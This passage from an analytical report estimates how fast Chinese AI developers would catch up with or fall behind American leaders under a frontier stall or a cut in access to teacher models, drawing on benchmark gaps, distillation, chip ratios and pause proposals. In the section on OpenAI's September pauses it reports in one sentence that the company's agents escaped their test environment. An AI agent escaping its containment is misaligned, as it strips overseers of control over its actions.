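Much of the rest came from building bigger models. Among models that Alibaba and Baichuan released in September 2023, doubling the size added 6 or 7 points. Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, scored 13 points higher than the 6-billion-parameter version. In eight months, Chinese developers went from models of 13 or 14 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V2's 236 billion, although DeepSeek-V2 uses only some of its parameters for each token. They could have achieved most of that increase in size regardless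 of what the leading developers did.

By the end of 2024, eight other developers had passed GPT-4's original score: Anthropic in February, Google in May, Meta and Mistral in July, Alibaba in September, and Microsoft, xAI and DeepSeek in December. Epoch AI counts scores within a point of each other as equal, so it dates the first Chinese match to May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4. Anthropic later took the lead, so at least one follower overtook a leader whose best model had not improved.

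Under the earlier catch-up equation, a fully dependent follower's progress should slow as it approaches the frontier. Between May and early September 2024, the best Chinese model was 3 to 5 points behind, so a fully dependent follower would have gained points at a rate of 5 to 9 a year. The best Chinese score rose from 124.6 in May to 129.1 on 19 September, a rate of 12 points a year. This suggests that Chinese developers made some progress of their own, but the intervals around the two scores overlap. The equation also assumes that spillover from published research shrinks as the gap narrows, which may not be true.

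This is the closest the industry has come to a frontier stall with open access to teacher models. It moderately supports the prediction that followers would close most of the gap within a year or so. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would keep improving after that, because better models were available to learn from by the time Alibaba passed GPT-4.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. It showed users a summary of the models' reasoning but not the full trace, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days later. R1 scored 3 points higher than o1-mini and 3 points lower than the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December.

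The shift to reasoning models raised scores by about the same amount on both sides. The first ones raised the frontier by 6.6 points in a day, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had released less than a month earlier on the same base model. Without R1's gain, the gap in January 2025 would have been almost 10 points. DeepSeek's reasoning training was therefore the largest cause of the second closing. A slow frontier can't explain it, because the American lead had grown quickly the previous autumn.

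OpenAI's American rivals were no faster than DeepSeek. Google released an updated reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the day after R1, and it scored 3.5 points lower. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out a month later and scored 2 points higher. Alibaba released a preview of its QwQ reasoning model in November, 11 weeks after o1-preview. So at least four developers built reasoning models within six months of o1-preview, even though OpenAI did not sell o1's full traces to any of them.

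This is fairly strong evidence that hiding reasoning traces does not stop capable followers from reproducing a new method. It is weaker evidence about a full access cut, because developers could still collect o1's answers and summaries, and OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. The training data for DeepSeek's base model also included ordinary web pages containing OpenAI answers. R1-Zero's simple recipe suggests that the method may also have been unusually easy to reproduce.

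OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek in January 2025 was probably larger than the 3-point gap suggested. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. The released version scored 147.1, more than 7 points higher than R1.

### Restrictions that leaked

Leaders have tightened access in other ways. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China. In May 2025, Google replaced Gemini's reasoning traces with summaries. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated. Epoch AI's scores show no consistent change afterward:

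| Restriction | Date | Gap at the time | Three months later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blocks API traffic from China | 9 July 2024 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| OpenAI hides o1's reasoning | 12 September 2024 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Google hides Gemini's reasoning | 20 May 2025 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies | 5 September 2025 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

A single release can change these figures a lot. The gap was 10 points six months after OpenAI's block, but eleven days later the release of R1 reduced it to 3. The final figure for Anthropic's rule was 8 points until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro that same day.

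The widening after Anthropic's rule looks most like the effect of an access cut, although many Chinese developers never lost access to Claude, as Anthropic's reports of fraudulent accounts show. SCSP describes "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass a customer's requests to an American API and hide where they came from. Many customers may only want to use the models, but a developer can collect training data the same way. OpenAI's 2024 block left businesses a more official route to its models, through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

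Developers also still had other teacher models. When Google hid Gemini's reasoning, anyone could already download R1 and generate complete reasoning traces with it. A developer that lost access to Claude in September 2025 could still train on R1's output or on that of the next open-weight release.

Computing power better explains the widening. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that DeepSeek used only about a quarter more computing power to train DeepSeek-V3.2, in December 2025, than to train the March version of DeepSeek-V3. The December model still scored 9 points higher, a considerable improvement. But Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 16 times its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2. The US government had also changed its chip rules repeatedly. It banned sales of Nvidia's H800 to China in October 2023, stopped sales of the weaker H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer.

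Legal access alone explains little about how closely Western followers kept up with the frontier. In July 2024, Mistral Large 2 scored 127.5, higher than any Chinese model and 2.5 points below the frontier. By late April 2026, Mistral Medium 3.5 was 19 points below the frontier and more than 8 below Kimi K2.6, although Mistral had faced no regional block. Meta, which has far more chips than Mistral, was only a point behind the frontier in July 2024. It fell about 12 points behind with Llama 4 in April 2025, then narrowed the gap to 6 points with Muse Spark a year later.

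This does not prove that teacher models are useless. The leaders' terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, and Western companies may have followed this rule more often than Chinese ones. Mistral may also have chosen to spend its smaller budget on cheaper models. But permission to use an API was not enough to keep a follower near the frontier.

Together, these restrictions are weak evidence that a partial cut does little damage. They provide almost no evidence about a complete cut, because no leader has managed to impose one.

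### Claude Mythos Preview

Withholding a model from the public should be more effective, since no one can then buy access through a fraudulent account. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software.

Mythos Preview has no general score from Epoch AI, so Epoch AI's scores can't show when a follower matched it. The score may be missing because Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks. Anthropic plots a score for the model on its own version of the index, and abstatisticalconsulting extracted the values from that plot in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. But Anthropic's version relies heavily on private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, as hugobowne notes in *Epoch AI*. It would therefore be a mistake to compare Kimi K3 with Mythos Preview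 by subtracting one model's score from the other's.

The evidence on hacking is better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons found the two models almost level, but they used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. The lead is mainly in turning known flaws into working attacks. It's less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding new flaws.

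No open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by July. Kimi K3 scored little more than half as much on ExploitBench. Barry found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, but that doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview by October. Counting that lag back from mid-October gives a range from mid-March to mid-April, and Mythos Preview was released within that range.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, probably caught up with Claude Mythos Preview at hacking. On AISI's simulated networks, it matched Claude Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. It was the first open-weight model to get that far, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network. It therefore lagged Mythos Preview by six to seven months, within the usual range for hacking.

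A normal lag is surprising if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend. Closed models would then ordinarily have reached its level in November 2026, and open-weight models four to seven months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived at least five months earlier than this estimate, so followers seem to have sped up along with the leaders without being able to query the model that started the acceleration.

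The inference is shaky because the seven-month estimate comes from benchmarks that mostly test writing attacks, while AISI tested whole attacks on networks. Followers could also learn from other strong models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Claude Fable 5 followed in June. The episode is modest evidence that keeping one model private doesn't hold followers back for long, at least when competitors soon sell something almost as good.

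### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026, and access returned about two weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. This timing limits how much Moonshot could have gained from Fable 5's answers.

Moonshot could have collected enough answers in the first three days if it had matched the pace of the Alibaba-affiliated operators, but using them would have been harder. Example solutions help most before reinforcement learning, and Moonshot then had to train nine specialist models and combine them. It would have had almost five weeks for all this after the first three days, which is tight but perhaps enough for part of the work. Answers collected in July would have come too late for anything except a final round of fine-tuning, selecting problems or grading. Moonshot therefore had time for some distillation from Fable 5,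 but hardly enough for it to have been the basis of Kimi K3.

The model's score doesn't need a special explanation either. Kimi K3 was more than four months behind on Epoch AI's index, although Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as reported by Shen (2026) in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted that its preliminary score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. The later score of 157.3 also fits, since a straight line from R1 to Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May, predicts about 155 for mid-July, which is within the margin of error.

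A follower's trend already includes whatever it usually gains from teacher models, so Moonshot's being on trend does not show that it did without them. It does suggest that a few extra days or weeks with the newest teacher made no dramatic difference. Axios names smuggled Nvidia chips as another American contribution to Chinese models, and these could have helped Moonshot regardless of when Fable 5 was available.

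Kimi K3.1 Pro is more likely to show Fable 5's influence, because Moonshot had about three months to use Fable 5's answers. Yet one of its clearest improvements was in hacking, where Anthropic restricted what Fable 5 would answer. Moonshot may have learned from another company's model or built better training tasks. Either way, the improvement is weak evidence that a follower can catch up in a field where the best-known teacher model's answers are restricted.

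### The quiet summer and OpenAI's pauses

The public frontier slowed again briefly in 2026. Between 23 April and 1 September, the highest score on Epoch AI's index rose by less than a point. The gap to the best Chinese model fell from 11 points in April to 5 points twelve weeks later, in July. The frontier would normally have gained about 3 points in that time, so the slowdown explains a little under half of the fall. The rest came from Chinese models improving faster than the frontier normally does.

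Alibaba's best score rose by 7 points between April and early August. Distillation is an obvious rival explanation for that gain, because Alibaba-affiliated operators were collecting Claude's answers on an enormous scale from April to June. But Moonshot's best score rose by 6 points between April and July, and DeepSeek's rose by 6 between April and mid-August, although nobody has published a count of comparable campaigns by either company in those months. Either all three were distilling heavily, which is possible, or something else was also helping them.

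This episode resembles the year after GPT-4 and is weak further evidence that followers approach a frontier that stops moving. It was too short to show whether followers would have passed the frontier. Mantell and Stewart report that by October the leading models scored well above the summer's best.

OpenAI's interruptions that September are much harder to see in the data. The company paused training for the second time after its agents escaped their test environment, and at the end of the month it canceled a model release over safety concerns. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that failed training runs, pauses and the canceled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Yet GPT-6 Astra topped the index within weeks. Claude Fable 5.2's record score in November, reported by Bogaart and colleagues, was 6 points above Epoch AI's earlier trend line and at the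 upper edge of its 90% range.

A month's pause would set the frontier back about 1.2 points at its average pace, less than the uncertainty in a typical model's score. Anthropic and Google also kept releasing models, so the public frontier could advance while OpenAI paused training. The September pauses therefore provide almost no evidence about a frontier stall, which would require all the leading developers to stop for long enough that the scores showed it.

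## Analysts' estimates of the two scenarios

No past episode resembles a long frontier stall or a complete access cut, so forecasts of either have to combine partial evidence with judgment. Several analysts made such forecasts in 2026, usually while arguing about whether the United States should tighten its controls on China or slow its own laboratories. Few show a calculation, but most give enough numbers to reconstruct one.

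Earlier forecasts are a reason to treat these estimates with caution. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. The Chinese models were within 3 ECI points in July 2025 but 7 points behind by November.

### How much computing a teacher saves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to explain how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay so close to them. Such a developer could copy the leaders' methods, train on the leaders' models, or invent better methods of its own, and only the last could take it past the frontier.

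Epoch AI doubts that followers invent faster. Testing ideas takes a lot of computing power, and leaders can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. However, a shortage of chips does push followers towards efficient designs, and a leader may hesitate to try an untested idea in a very expensive training run.

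Copying methods helps followers, but it takes time. Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release might need three months to train its own version, while the leaders kept advancing.

That leaves the leaders' models, which Epoch AI considers the best explanation of the three. It guesses that training on their outputs cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, though not tenfold. The evidence comes from three cases:

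- When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the students matched models that had used several times more pretraining computation on a science test, and orders of magnitude more on a mathematics test.
- The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so this is an upper limit on what distillation saved.
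- OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time.

All three cases involve students that are small or much smaller than their teachers, so the saving for a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro could be much lower. However, the R1 result is more relevant to closed teachers than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI describes the experiment as using the teacher's full probabilities, but DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on R1's text.

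If the frontier's effective computing, meaning the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, grows tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth as much would trail by 12 months without a teacher. A teacher that cut the follower's computing needs threefold would reduce the lag to about six months, and a fivefold cut would reduce it to less than four.

Six months is close to the measured lag, but this may be a coincidence because tenfold is only a round number. On these assumptions, losing all teachers would add six to eight months. An access cut should add less time, because followers could still use stored outputs and open-weight teachers.

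### Anthropic's forecast of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contains the best-known forecast of what would happen if followers lost access to American chips and models. Anthropic says Chinese developers are close to the frontier partly because of talent, but mostly because of two workarounds: they smuggle or rent American chips, and they use American models as teachers and research tools. Anthropic thinks that if Washington closed both routes, it might be possible to lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

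Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at that range, but the catch-up equation gives the rates of follower progress it implies. If both routes had closed in mid-2026, with followers 8 points behind and the frontier rising by 14 points a year, a lag of 12 to 24 months in mid-2028 would be a gap of 14 to 28 points. Followers would have to gain 11 points a year by themselves to end up 14 points behind, but only 4 points a year to end up 28 behind. The range therefore covers followers that progress on their own at anywhere from less than 30% to nearly 80% of the frontier's rate.

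Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because Claude competes with cheap open-weight models. The forecast could still be right, and the evidence about chips is fairly strong. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total processing performance of Huawei's 2026 production at 4% of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. But this comparison overstates the current gap between developers, because several Chinese companies train on Nvidia chips abroad.

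The larger problem is that the forecast combines the effects of losing teacher models and losing chips. If Chinese developers were 18 months behind in 2028, the loss of computing power could account for most of the gap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also combines the two and gives a lag of up to nine months, only slightly longer than some current measurements.

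Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a much larger estimate. It describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China would spend ten years catching up in chip production and meanwhile smuggle chips and take American advances, keeping the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. Both figures look too high for released models, because followers trail by months today. The difference between them, about three years, may still be a fair guess at the essay's estimate of how much smuggling and copying would narrow the gap.

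### The case that an access cut would do little harm

Some people who train models expect much less damage. They think a teacher mainly supplies cold-start data, which a follower could replace at a higher cost by hiring experts or keeping its own model's correct answers.

They also argue that getting a model to its first successes is rarely the bottleneck. The harder problems are building varied environments, stopping models from exploiting flaws in the verifier, and keeping training stable when some attempts come from a slightly older copy of the model. A follower has to solve these problems whether or not it has access to Claude.

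DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports this view for mathematics, and the environments MiniMax and Moonshot have built make it credible for programming. But leading models may contribute in more ways than this view allows. Z.ai relied on them to select training problems and judge its search agents, so losing access would affect work that, on this view, doesn't depend on teachers.

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, takes a middle position. It credits Chinese developers with strong research, substantial computing and good pretrained models, and sees distillation as a cheap way to close the last and most expensive part of the gap to the frontier. A small share of a model's total improvement could account for a large share of its cost. This would explain why people who emphasize capability expect little effect from cutting access to teacher models, while people who emphasize money expect a large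 one.

Sequoia adds that some of the gains return to the West through American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. Those companies have no legal way to train on the American models directly. If the leaders sold them that right, a cut aimed at China would hurt Western followers less and might even put them ahead of their Chinese rivals.

### From computing power to research speed

Analysts who disagree about teacher models mostly agree that computing power matters more, but they measure the leaders' advantage in very different ways. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. CSIS notes that the real gap was larger because the American chips were better. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the ratio of total capacity at about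 seven to one in November 2026. Parrack puts it at nine to one, and an estimate that Anthropic cites reaches eleven to one if Washington tightens its controls.

Parrack goes further than the others by converting computing into research speed. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing as a comparable Chinese one, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If speed grows as some power $x$ of computing, then

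$$3.5^{x} = 1.9, \qquad x = \frac{\ln 1.9}{\ln 3.5} \approx 0.51$$

An exponent of about one half means that a laboratory needs roughly four times the compute to double its research speed. Returns diminish because some experiments must wait for the results of others, and because laboratories try their best ideas first.

The same exponent gives a rough estimate of how much progress a follower would make alone. A follower that does research at $1/1.9$ of the leader's speed would gain about 7.4 points while the leader gained 14, if points rise in proportion to research. Other ratios give the following results:

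| Comparison | Computing ratio | Ratio of research speeds | Follower's own progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, number of chips | 3.1 | 1.8 | 7.8 points |
| Parrack, leading laboratories | 3.5 | 1.9 | 7.4 points |
| Freedom Frequency, national capacity | 7 | 2.7 | 5.2 points |
| Parrack, national capacity | 9 | 3.1 | 4.5 points |
| Epoch AI, Anthropic against MiniMax and Zhipu combined | Over 10 | Over 3.2 | Under 4.3 points |
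| Anthropic, national capacity under tighter controls | 11 | 3.4 | 4.1 points |

A follower that started 8 points behind would, after a year without any spillover, be 14 points behind in the most favorable case and 18 in the least favorable. At the frontier's average pace, that is a lag of 12 to 15 months. Because of the square-root rule, the forecast depends much less on the computing ratio than one would expect from the political argument over chips.

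The result is more sensitive to the exponent, which nobody has measured well. With an exponent of 0.3, the American laboratory's research would be only 1.5 times as fast, and the follower would gain 9.6 points a year on its own. With an exponent of 0.7, the laboratory's research would be 2.4 times as fast, and the follower would gain 5.8 points. The calculation also assumes equally talented researchers and ignores the follower's access to published research.

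The computing ratio between laboratories seems more relevant than the one between countries, since a laboratory can't train a model on its competitors' chips. CSIS similarly argues that what matters is whether China can gather enough computing in one place for a single laboratory to match the Americans. If China pooled all its computing and the largest American company held a fifth of its country's capacity, a national ratio of nine to one would give that company 1.8 times as much computing as the Chinese project. Its research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

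These ratios are of little use for assessing some Western followers. Amazon and Meta have plenty of chips, so a lack of computing power can't explain why their models trail. Mistral is short of computing power by comparison, but it can buy more if it raises the money, whereas American law limits what Moonshot can buy.

### What a pause would do to followers

Many of the employees and executives who want to slow AI development worry that China would use the time to overtake. On 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* that today's lag therefore matters less than what the lag would be if American companies slowed down. To estimate that lag, they divided Chinese models' capabilities into home-grown ones, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, and those China derives from the United States. The second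 group includes capabilities gained through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as research tools.

They single out distillation because it may have a large effect and would be relatively easy to stop. The division is useful, but a large American-derived share would not by itself mean that followers stop when the Americans do. The channels respond differently to the two scenarios:

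| Channel | If the frontier stalls | If followers lose access to new models |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Continue | Continue |
| Purchased environments | Continue | Continue unless sellers are also restricted |
| Distillation | Continues until followers have learned what the old models can teach | Continues only with stored outputs and open-weight teachers |
| American models as research tools | Continue at the old level | End, so followers switch to open-weight models |
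| Espionage and returning researchers | Bring less that is new | Continue |

Smuggled chips are the most important difference because they count as American-derived in this scheme but would keep running if American research paused. A follower could therefore depend on American technology for most of its progress and keep advancing during a pause.

The August 2026 essay *America First* considers whether Chinese progress depends so heavily on American releases that limiting the pace of American models would slow everyone down without a treaty. It mentions a rough breakdown of the sources of Kimi K3's abilities, which the independent researcher Gavin Leech shared just after the model's release, but its author did not know how confident Leech was in the estimates and calls the whole argument speculation. The essay proposes measuring what proportion of each non-American release depends on the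 public capabilities of American models, since nobody has published a reliable figure.

Even if the proportion were high, the leaders' advantage would shrink during a pause because followers could still learn from existing models. The essay suggests that American companies could keep their lead by slowing public releases while still improving their models privately. That would amount to an access cut and give up the main safety benefit of a pause.

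In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect domestic pacing to slow China somewhat, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill from and worse algorithms to steal. This slowdown is consistent with the catch-up equation for any follower that depends on the leaders at all.

Most proposals would slow the leaders rather than stop them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of its computing that a company uses to make models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving their successors) by a year. In their example, a company initially uses 64% of its computing this way. Under Parrack's exponent, cutting that to 15% would reduce its research speed to a little under half.

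The frontier would then gain 6.7 points a year instead of 14. A follower that started 8 points behind and gained 7.4 points a year on its own, plus spillover, would be about 3 points behind after a year and would catch up in nearly three years. Most of the narrowing would come from spillover, so combining the cap with an access cut would keep the gap almost constant. In this illustration, restricting access protects a lead much better when the leaders slow their development than when they continue at full speed.

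Short pauses would reduce the lead much less. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that American companies could slow down for a month without losing the lead. This holds on any plausible view of followers, since even an independent follower gains only about 1.2 points in a month. In the replies, a commenter notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 on the ECI when it came out on 23 October, exactly six months after GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that level.

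With Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, the gap in November was about 12 points. If frontier training stalled, a follower that makes half of its progress on its own would need about 12.5 months to close that gap, compared with 9.5 months for a gap of 8 points.

AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* is also optimistic, but adds that the US should seek reciprocal restraint from China. Chinese restraint would matter more the longer a slowdown lasted.

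### Checking the forecasts against each other

Under the catch-up equation, analysts cannot consistently predict both that losing access to teacher models would cripple followers and that followers would quickly overtake a paused frontier, unless they point to a difference between the scenarios, such as the supply of chips.

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Anthropic argues that distillation and American chips keep Chinese developers close, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. These positions appear inconsistent at first, because a pause would seem fairly safe if Chinese developers depended so heavily on American companies.

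Different assumptions about chips explain much of the conflict between the estimates. In a one-sided pause, Chinese developers would keep the chips that Anthropic's 2028 scenario assumes they lose, so they would make more progress of their own than in that scenario. They could also still learn from the old models. With that help, even a follower gaining only 4 points a year on its own would close an 8-point gap with a stalled frontier in about a year.

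It would then move ahead slowly, while a follower gaining 11 points on its own would catch up in under eight months and pull away quickly. Anthropic can therefore consistently expect a 24-month lead and fear being overtaken rapidly in a pause only if it attributes most of that lead to chips. Amodei has called for pacing, which suggests that the objection is to stopping alone, not to slowing down.

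Parrack passes the test more easily. A follower with half the leader's research speed would fall much further behind after a cut and catch up considerably in a stall, and Parrack allows for both. Parrack reasons that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, so the argument that the losses from pacing are acceptable doesn't depend on keeping a lead in model quality.

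If China spent half its computing on research and the United States matched only that amount, the United States would have $(9-0.5)/0.5 = 17$ times as much left for other uses. If three American companies each matched it separately, the United States would have 15 times as much left. This is a strong argument against the fear of falling behind economically or militarily, as long as the number of AI copies matters more than the quality of the best model. The argument would be weaker for hacking, where a slightly better model may find a flaw that thousands of copies of a worse one miss.

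Lifland and colleagues are also consistent with *America First*, since both expect followers to slow down when there is less to copy. Epoch AI makes no forecast for a pause, but its reasoning implies that followers would find it easier to catch up than to overtake, because they can catch up by copying but would need their own inventions to go further.

If Moonshot barely needs Claude, as people who expect a cut to do little harm believe, it would keep improving at close to its current pace during an American pause. It would reach the old frontier within about eight months and then pass it. This view is reasonable, but it implies that a long one-sided pause would be risky.

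### AI systems that do AI research

All these estimates could become outdated if AI systems take over much of AI research. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to develop the means to pace automated AI research internationally. According to a summary by IFP (the Institute for Progress), they claimed that their companies are close to fully automating this research. Fist, Khan and colleagues agree in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that evidence supports the claim of rapid progress in that direction.

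Anthropic expects this to widen the gap. Developers with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, and once models do the research, more chips also mean more researchers. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered the benefit noticeable at most, but thought it would probably grow a great deal within a few years and could widen the gap even if the computing ratio stayed the same. In Parrack's terms, the exponent would rise. If it rose from 0.51 to 0.7, the Chinese laboratory would do research at 42% of the American one's speed, down from 53%.

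A faster frontier also widens the score gap because followers need time to train their models, regardless of what they know. A three-month delay adds 3.5 points to the gap when the frontier gains 14 points a year, and nearly 7 when it gains 27 points a year, its pace between April and November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this pattern. Its six-month lag at release was ordinary, but the gap soon grew to 12 points. However, this is a single comparison with an unusually strong competitor, so it doesn't establish a trend.

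Followers can also automate research, and copying may be easier to automate than inventing because the follower knows what result to aim for. If followers lost access to American models, they would have worse research assistants, but they could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro and other open-weight models to write code and run experiments.

If AI doubled everyone's research speed and left the ratio between leaders and followers unchanged, events in both scenarios would happen faster. After a total loss of spillover, the follower that makes about half the leader's progress would be 21 points behind within a year, instead of 15. In a stall, it would catch up in five and a half months instead of nine, because its automated researchers would keep working while the leaders' were idle. A pause of a given length would therefore become riskier for the leaders as research became more automated, unless it also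 covered the followers.

Theft could eliminate the advantage. In July 2026, the cybersecurity start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a government could do the same, and that a stolen automated researcher would erase the American lead just when it mattered most. The thief would still need chips to run it, so a follower with less computing would not become the leader's equal. Blocking API accounts would not prevent such a theft, but a pause would give companies time to improve their security, which is one of Parrack's reasons for recommending it.
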